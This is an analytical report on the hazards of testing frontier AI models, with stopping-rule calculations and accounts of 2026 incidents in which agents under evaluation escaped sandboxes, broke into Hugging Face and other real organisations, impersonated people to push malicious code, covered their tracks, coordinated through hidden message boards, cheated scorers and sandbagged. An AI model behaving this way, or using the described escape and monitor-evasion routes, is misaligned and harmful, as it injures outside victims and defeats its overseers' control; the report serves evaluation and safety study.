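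The tool weighs precision against compute but not against harm, and developers do not always need a precise estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. Under the simplified rule, the evaluator should continue, because the interval after 12 successes is still about 24 points wide. But one success was enough for a developer who only wanted to know whether the model could break in. The other 11 runs showed how reliable it was and added to the test hazard. Pilditch distinguishes his approach from rules that stop once the evidence is strong enough to decide between hypotheses. Such a rule would suit this question better.

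### Adding harm to the stopping rule

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) comes closer to what a developer needs. It studies how to choose the best of several models or prompts when each test uses resources such as money, time or human effort. The objective is the expected quality of the final choice minus the total cost of the tests. The simplest way to include harm is to add the expected harm of each run to its cost.

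This isn't quite enough, because Xie and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal when the costs are fixed in advance. The expected harm from a run depends on whether the model is dangerous, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. A rule for this case has to update the hazard after each result. Let *p* be the current chance that the model is unsafe, *G* the gain from scaling and *L* the loss. Suppose that a run costs *c* and that, with an unsafe model, it triggers the loss with probability *h* or harmlessly reveals the danger with probability *r*. The value of the best decision is then

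*V*(*p*) = max{0, (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, −*c* − *phL* + [1 − *p*(*h* + *r*)] × *V*(*p*′)}.

The developer compares refraining, scaling now, and doing one more run. After a clean run, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to *p*′ = *p*(1 − *h* − *r*)/[1 − *p*(*h* + *r*)]. If a run reveals the danger, the developer refrains.

If *c* is negligible and the developer can keep testing indefinitely, every unsafe model is eventually detected or causes the loss, and a share *h*/(*h* + *r*) cause the loss. Testing is therefore worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* × *h*/(*h* + *r*). With the usual 10% chance that the model is unsafe, a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, testing is worthwhile if an unsafe model is at least about 1.2 times as likely to be detected as to cause the loss. With a loss of 1,000, it has to be about 110 times as likely.

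So the developer needs to know how many harmless warnings a dangerous model gives for each time it does irreversible harm. The only available counts are of much smaller harms, such as the 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts that Willison (2026) quotes from AISI's report on its July incident. These could serve as warnings in the formula, but nobody knows how many to expect before a catastrophe.

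### When the score depends on how evaluators count cheating

More runs reduce random error but don't resolve disagreements about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

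| How METR treats attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | No reliable estimate |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. More runs on the same tasks might narrow each interval, but would not show which estimate to use. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. Counting it as success can overstate the ability the task was meant to measure, though in a hacking test, breaking into the scoring system is evidence of a dangerous skill.

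METR considers none of these estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, mainly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in abilities. The time-horizon test therefore seems to have had little effect on that judgment. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

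Cheating is common in hacking tests too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore checks transcripts by hand as well as with an automated monitor. Larger budgets make this harder because longer runs leave more to check.

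### Models that recognise a test or hold back

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models recognise tests, notes that recognition can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because evaluators are watching, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites two findings from developers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation of its behaviour. The model may have recognised the test more often than that without mentioning it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training a model not to scheme reduced its covert actions but also made it more aware of its situation, so some of the reduction may have come from the model recognising the test.

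A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour change as separate questions and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because it makes a capable model look safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which a team tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging. In the first phase, the team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one model correctly. Random guessing would do at least that badly about 19% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that these methods are worse than guessing, but it gives no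 reason to trust them.

Training a model further on the task is a more direct remedy. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites several studies that used training to recover abilities researchers had hidden behind a password. It also notes that detectors that read a model's internal activity often fail to carry over to other models or kinds of deception. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses only a model's sequence of scores, which could help outside evaluators who can't examine the model's internals. The test is based on a simplified mathematical model of an agent's incentives.

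Sandbagging limits what an evaluator can learn from any number of runs. Suppose again that each run on an unsafe model has a 5% chance of revealing the danger, except that 5% of unsafe models sandbag in every run. The chance of missing an unsafe model is about 10% after 58 clean runs and just over 5% after 116, and more runs cannot reduce it below 5%.

If *g* is the share of unsafe models that always hold back, unlimited harmless testing is worth 0.9 − 2*g* when the loss is 20, so a *g* of 5% lowers the value only from 0.9 to 0.8. When the loss is 1,000, the value is 0.9 − 100*g*, so the test is worthless unless *g* is below 0.9%. No one has measured *g* for dangerous models. A developer facing a loss that large would do better to work on lowering *g*, through further training or interpretability research, than to run the same test more times.

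## Incident reports: harm done during AI tests in 2026

In 2026, evaluators gave AI agents larger budgets and harder tasks than before, and in several tests the agents attacked real people and companies. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of its own case, so most of the evidence on the harm tests can cause comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

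In late July, AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge on one of the networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

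In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the challenge. It posed as several invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

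The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper that Willison describes. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

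AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days. AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the runs live could have caught the behavior sooner, but it had none in place.

AISI admits that, as models improved, it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk. It had reason to reconsider, because it had published its findings on cheating in hacking tests on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions.

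AISI also mistakenly gave some agents the wrong instructions, which made the challenge look impossible to solve within its rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents with the correct instructions broke the rules too. The general prompt may also have encouraged persistence. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quoted a line that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

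It is unclear how plainly the prompt set limits. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents not to misuse the internet or deceive people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used the internet in ways the prompt forbade in both of its actions, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. The prompt may have banned some uses and not mentioned others.

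### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident did much more damage. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off its filters against hacking but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. The agents could get software only through a shared internal service.

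The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, ran their own commands on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says that the research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of this.

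About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board during the week of the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats.

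OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with an accidentally impossible task tries to attack the shared service |
| 12 May | An agent uses the service to leave a note for other agents, and others soon find and write similar notes |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team sees disallowed access |
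| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that it need not be stopped |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
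| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It responded on 5 July, but the agents found another way out within a day of testing resuming. Fixing each flaw only after an agent uses it works badly when the agents' task is to find flaws.

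OpenAI had trained the research model while agents had access to the message board and the internet, which may have made matters worse by teaching the model to look for both.

The independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, spent six days at OpenAI, and the company asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

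### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents because four of them involved break-ins at the same company.

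All three incidents happened in tests Irregular had built. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the machines connected. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring it uses in its released models.

In the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. The model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. The model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued.

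Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database.

When the third model, an unreleased research model, could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

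The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January. Its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found no other case as severe.

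Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' reasoning treated the real internet as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward continuing.

The new explanation rests partly on an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that its targets might be real but acted against them about as often as before.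 It abandoned its original plan to upload the package only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents. A later experiment makes this less certain. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of these runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours, may therefore have little effect by the end.

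In the Mythos 5 run, the model reached the internet at about its 30th action, had decided to upload the package by about its 70th, and published it at about its 1,400th. Someone watching the run would have had more than 1,300 actions between the decision and the upload in which to stop it, and the evaluators could still have learned that the model was willing to publish the package.

### What the evaluators chose and what went wrong

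| Organisation | Deliberate choices | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Filters off; open internet access; a hard new challenge | Wrong instructions in some runs; an outdated judgment of the risk |
| OpenAI | Filters off; a model trained for persistence; a shared software service | Isolation that failed; warnings that staff missed or did not act on |
| Anthropic | Filters off; long runs; realistic fictional targets | An internet connection that neither company knew about |

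All three organisations switched off the filters to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic notes that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Switching off the filters adds little hazard in a sealed network but much more in an open one, so an evaluator who judges each component of test intensity separately will underestimate the hazard of combining them.

Task difficulty also contributed. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the models turned to real systems after failing to reach the fictional target. AISI's agents faced a very hard challenge, and OpenAI's first warning came from an agent with an impossible task. Evaluators need some tasks that the model can't solve in order to find its limit, but those tasks are also the most hazardous if models are most likely to break rules when they are stuck.

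### Why the accident rates can't be compared

AISI counted 10 runs in 122, a rate of 8.2%. Anthropic first counted three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. AISI's rate looks about 3,900 times as high, partly because AISI counted runs and Anthropic counted incidents. If Anthropic's six affected runs are used instead, its rate is one in 23,500 and the ratio falls to about 1,900. If the connected actions of AISI's agents count as a single incident, AISI's rate is one in 122, about 385 times the rate based on Anthropic's three incidents.

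The number of runs to divide by is just as uncertain. Most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs presumably had no live connection, so they could not have harmed anyone outside the tests. Dividing the four known incidents by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. For OpenAI, even a crude rate would mean little, because the 1,200 agents shared information and were in effect part of one large event.

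It helps to split the hazard into two parts:

hazard per run = chance that the agent can reach real systems × chance that it then does harm.

AISI gave every agent internet access, which set the first factor, the share of runs with a live connection, to 1. Mythos 5 then acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude models in Anthropic's tests also did harm in 21% of the runs that had a live connection. The six affected runs would then imply about 29 connected runs among the 141,006, and nearly all of the difference between the two organisations would come from containment rather than the models' conduct.

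Models' behavior also varies with the task. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. A developer that used the one in 47,000 figure to plan a test with open internet access could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of many thousands.

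The organisations also differed in how well they searched for incidents. AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated tools and human experts, while Anthropic's first search missed an entire set of runs. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

### What the incidents show about test hazard

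These incidents show that tests can cause harm outside the laboratory. *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, argues that the two disclosures in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

There is also good evidence that the danger of tests grew faster than evaluators' estimates of it. AISI says this was true of its own decision. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue that was part of a much larger problem, and the company's repairs in July held for a day. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company had never run a hacking test that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

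However, newer models are not necessarily more hazardous. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, and Anthropic thinks this is probably because of changes to its training. Evaluators also began looking much harder for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, so some of the apparent rise that summer reflects better detection.

The incidents provide very little evidence about the chance of irreversible catastrophe. If AISI's case counts as one incident, OpenAI's as one and Anthropic's as four, there were six incidents, none of them catastrophic. Even if 39% of such incidents led to catastrophe, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in six. The true rate for these models is surely much lower, since none of the attacks came close to causing a catastrophe, but that judgment is based on what the agents did, not on the count.

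A developer would need much more evidence to justify testing. In the earlier stopping calculation, with a loss 1,000 times the gain, testing was worthwhile only if a dangerous model was about 110 times as likely to give a harmless warning as to cause the loss. Showing this at 95% confidence by counting would take about 330 incidents without a catastrophe, and would still assume that future models resemble these. AISI's agent failed partly because a maintainer saw through it, and a more persuasive model might have succeeded.

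Investigating incidents more closely could help more than counting more of them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances. They could test this by replaying a run from the moment before the harm, as Anthropic did, without connecting the model to real systems.

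### Did the tests work, or were they the harm?

AISI describes its incident partly as a success. It says it exists to uncover such behaviour so that people can understand and address it before more capable models are widely deployed. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On this view, the incidents did fairly little harm and taught the organisations how their models behave, and the organisations have since changed how they run tests.

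The other view is that the tests created the danger. Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. The tests also harmed Hugging Face, the companies that Claude attacked, and the open-source maintainer, none of whom had agreed to take part.

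Both views are partly right, but the first gives the tests too much credit, because testers learn from a transcript only if someone reads it. Anthropic's January incident happened before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August, when the model had been in use for months. If someone had read that transcript in January, Anthropic might have discovered the open connection and avoided the other three incidents. OpenAI's agents likewise showed in May and June what they would do, before the attack on Hugging Face.

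The evaluators could also have learned much of this more safely. Anthropic's later simulations reproduced the harmful behavior without any outside victims. However, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Anthropic also needed real incidents to know which simulation to build. The first incident was therefore valuable evidence, but the later ones were much less valuable, without a similar drop in harm to outsiders.

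## The rules developers and evaluators use to limit or stop testing

After the incidents of summer 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they test models, and OpenAI interrupted its training several times. Most of the new rules are meant to make tests safer. Developers also have an older practice of treating a model as dangerous when they can't show that it isn't, which makes some tests unnecessary.

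### Precautionary classification

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections it had designed for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, although it had not determined that the model had reached that level. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" ability in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

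OpenAI later applied the same precaution to Astra, a model it was still developing. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from releasing a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, so it slowed development until the safeguards were ready, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

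OpenAI could make that decision without finding out whether Astra had crossed the threshold. Suppose protecting a model loses 2 units of value, leaving a dangerous model unprotected loses 20, and the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Protecting it without further testing loses 2. A perfect, harmless test would let the developer protect the model only if necessary, for an average loss of 1. The test is therefore worth at most 1, the expected loss from unnecessary protection.

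If a perfect test has probability *h* of triggering the loss when the model is dangerous, it is worth 1 − 9*h*, so it breaks even when *h* is about 11%. If the test also misses one dangerous model in ten, it breaks even at about 1.2%. With a loss of 1,000, a test that misses one in ten is worthless even if it is harmless. These figures assume that the protections work. If they don't, the developer has to consider refraining, and a test that informs that decision could be worth much more.

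Evaluators will probably have to rely on precaution more often, because a test can help rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post. Developers also have little time to build harder tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) appeared eight months before OpenAI said it could not rule out the next level up.

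### What precaution costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between tasks. The company also had to rebuild its training and testing environments, and it reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Eleven days after the announcement about Astra, a significant number of Astra training runs and tests were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standard.

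Precaution also gives developers less information about how dangerous their models are. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's framework, so once the company treats a model as Critical, no higher level exists to require stronger protections for a later, more dangerous model. OpenAI has said that it needs a broader approach and plans to revise the framework.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is also vague. With the numbers above, protecting the model without testing it is better than leaving it unprotected if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10%. With a loss of 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.2%. OpenAI's announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), gave no probability, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the company was being.

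OpenAI continued to assess Astra after taking a precautionary approach, and it planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It no longer had to wait for the results before putting protections in place.

### Cutting the connection to real systems

To resume its riskiest tests after its July incident, AISI required itself to make changes, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. AISI reports that it had met these conditions by 1 October, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

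Anthropic and OpenAI also cut back internet access. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic found further cases in October, this time outside its hacking tests. In one, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university-hosted scientific tool, found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the university's server. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. It restricted live internet access across its internal tests until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It also moved some public tests offline or dropped them.

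OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company says it will do so until it has developed stronger security.

All of these rules lower the chance that an agent can reach real systems, but they do much less to change what it would do there. If one run in 1,000 had a working connection, and a model broke the rules as often as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July test, about one run in 5,000 would do harm. Anthropic is also trying to improve the models' conduct by fixing or removing training environments that reward a model for getting around restrictions on its tools.

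Offline tests can still reveal a lot. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to solve Zero Energy, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. But an offline test can't show how a model would treat real people, and a sealed environment doesn't keep the model from learning about the people outside. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation testing it and one of the human operators.

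Outside evaluators may not follow the same rules. OpenAI promised only to recommend security controls to its testing partners. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but they did not get any private data.

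### Stopping a run that is under way

OpenAI has published a rule for pausing training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

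eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes this as an immediate halt, but the rule depends on people carrying it out. Its main effect is to change what happens when staff are unsure. In June, OpenAI's on-call team let a suspicious run continue. Under the new rule, the team would have to stop such a run if the system had flagged a likely breach and they couldn't explain it. If letting a real breach continue does 100 times as much harm as pausing a run by mistake, pausing is worthwhile when more than about 1% of alarms are real.

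A breach on 20 September showed that fast detection isn't enough. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got around a weak filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically.

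Evaluators probably lose little information by monitoring tests. If an evaluator has a fixed computing budget and monitoring adds 20% to the cost of each run, the model gets about 17% fewer tokens. Based on the relationship between tokens and success that AISI measured in its hacking tests, this would lower the model's success rate by only about 1.4 percentage points.

### Which pauses stopped scaling

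The Preparedness Framework's High level only stops release, so OpenAI can keep building larger models while it works on safeguards. Several of the company's decisions in 2026 went further.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | Effect on scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Runs of its most advanced models in research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | Other work, with limited code execution soon restored | Partial |
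| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Astra work that did | Slower development |
| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks | Security improvements | Brief stop |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Stop at the largest scale |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most advanced models | Tests of its containment | Brief stop |

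In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. This training can make a model more capable without making it larger, so pausing the training is one way to hold off on scaling.

None of these pauses was meant to be permanent. The two-week and 11-day pauses were also too short to give competitors much of an advantage. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, a rival that kept working through both would have lengthened the cyber tasks its models can complete by about 13%.

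OpenAI's hold on its largest run is closest to the policy that follows from the threshold models for a developer that expects a warning. OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The hold helps only if problems appear in the smaller runs first.

The September pause, by contrast, was meant to repair the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models try to break out. They escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. The tests were somewhat hazardous themselves, since OpenAI told capable models to attack its defences and, as Exame reports, gave them source code and hints. But the company fixed the flaws the models found before it resumed training.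 The models also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, which its developers could then fix.

### Who decides that a test or model is safe enough

OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

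Some security specialists object to this arrangement. John Strand, who owns a security firm, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that companies can't be trusted to police themselves if they spent more than a year warning that safeguards were needed without adopting them. Nick Mo, who runs another firm, said restrictions mainly hurt legitimate customers, because open models that anyone can download already have similar abilities.

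Mo's claim seems overstated. AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Restricting the most capable closed models can therefore give defenders a few months to prepare, but not much longer.

Governments have added few binding rules about testing. NPR reports that six technology companies promised in a White House document to monitor their systems and work with an independent evaluator, but the steps are voluntary. The EU's AI Act recommends but does not require outside evaluation for large developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now arise during development itself. AISI wants to help write best practice that might later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements.

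Some limits on testing are unrelated to its dangers. NPR reports that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House asked the two companies in September not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The delay doesn't make any test safer, and it may leave AISI less time to find a danger.

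### Whether some claims are too dangerous to test

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think that certain claims should not be tested directly. Their main example is the claim that a sufficiently capable AI system would deceive its developers and take control. Testing this directly requires building such a system, and if the claim is true, the test causes the catastrophe. They propose testing a claim only if the expected value of the test is positive, and they think that here it is always negative, except when somebody else is about to do something even more dangerous. They want developers to coordinate because of this exception.

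This conclusion follows if the claim is likely enough and the loss large enough. Suppose the developer gains 1 from testing if the claim is false and is certain to lose *L* if it is true. The test is then worthwhile only if the probability that the claim is true is below 1/(1 + *L*), which is about 4.8% for a loss of 20 and 0.1% for a loss of 1,000. Someone who thinks the claim has a one in a million chance of being true could reasonably want to test it even with a loss of 1,000.

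In this example, testing the claim means scaling, so the argument is about whether to build the system. It is a much weaker objection to a sealed test of a model that already exists.

An opponent might reply that if nobody can test the claim, people with different priors can't settle their disagreement and can only campaign against each other. The obvious remedy is to test something safer that bears on the claim, such as whether AI systems become clumsy, detectable liars before they become skilled ones. People who oppose direct tests mostly accept such evidence, but doubt it reveals much about kinds of deception nobody has thought of. They also complain that researchers gather evidence in the easiest way rather than a slower, safer one. AISI's decision to give its agents open internet access in July supports this complaint.

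Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a way to judge a claim without testing it directly. They ask decision makers to write down why they think a system is safe, what evidence supports each step of their reasoning and which simplifications they relied on. The evidence can include direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but decision makers may have to rely on structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high. Those arguments also need some connection to fact.

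Barrett and colleagues, who developed the method, were able to apply it to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They did not try out their tests of whether a decision maker really understands the case. The method can make an argument easier to inspect, but two people may still disagree about its conclusion.

### Whether releasing a model untested is worse

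Evaluators usually defend testing by comparing it with releasing the model untested. In the earlier example with a loss of 20, the break-even hazard was 95% when the alternative was scaling and 34% when the alternative was refraining. The argument is therefore strong if a company is determined to release the model, but much weaker if the company might wait.

It also assumes that the company will act on a bad result. OpenAI did so in August, when its tests of Astra led it to suspend part of its work. Outside evaluators have less influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms to them". A test arranged a few days before a launch is less likely to change the company's plans.

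Test results can also help people other than the developer. After the Zero Energy results, an NCSC official urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so AISI's test could hardly have affected its initial release, but companies could still use the result to improve their defences. The earlier calculations leave out this benefit, so they somewhat undervalue tests with published results.

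A third assumption is that tests reveal how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. But he also said it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching. If he is right, the evaluators' case will weaken as models improve.

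### How the rules weigh harm against knowledge

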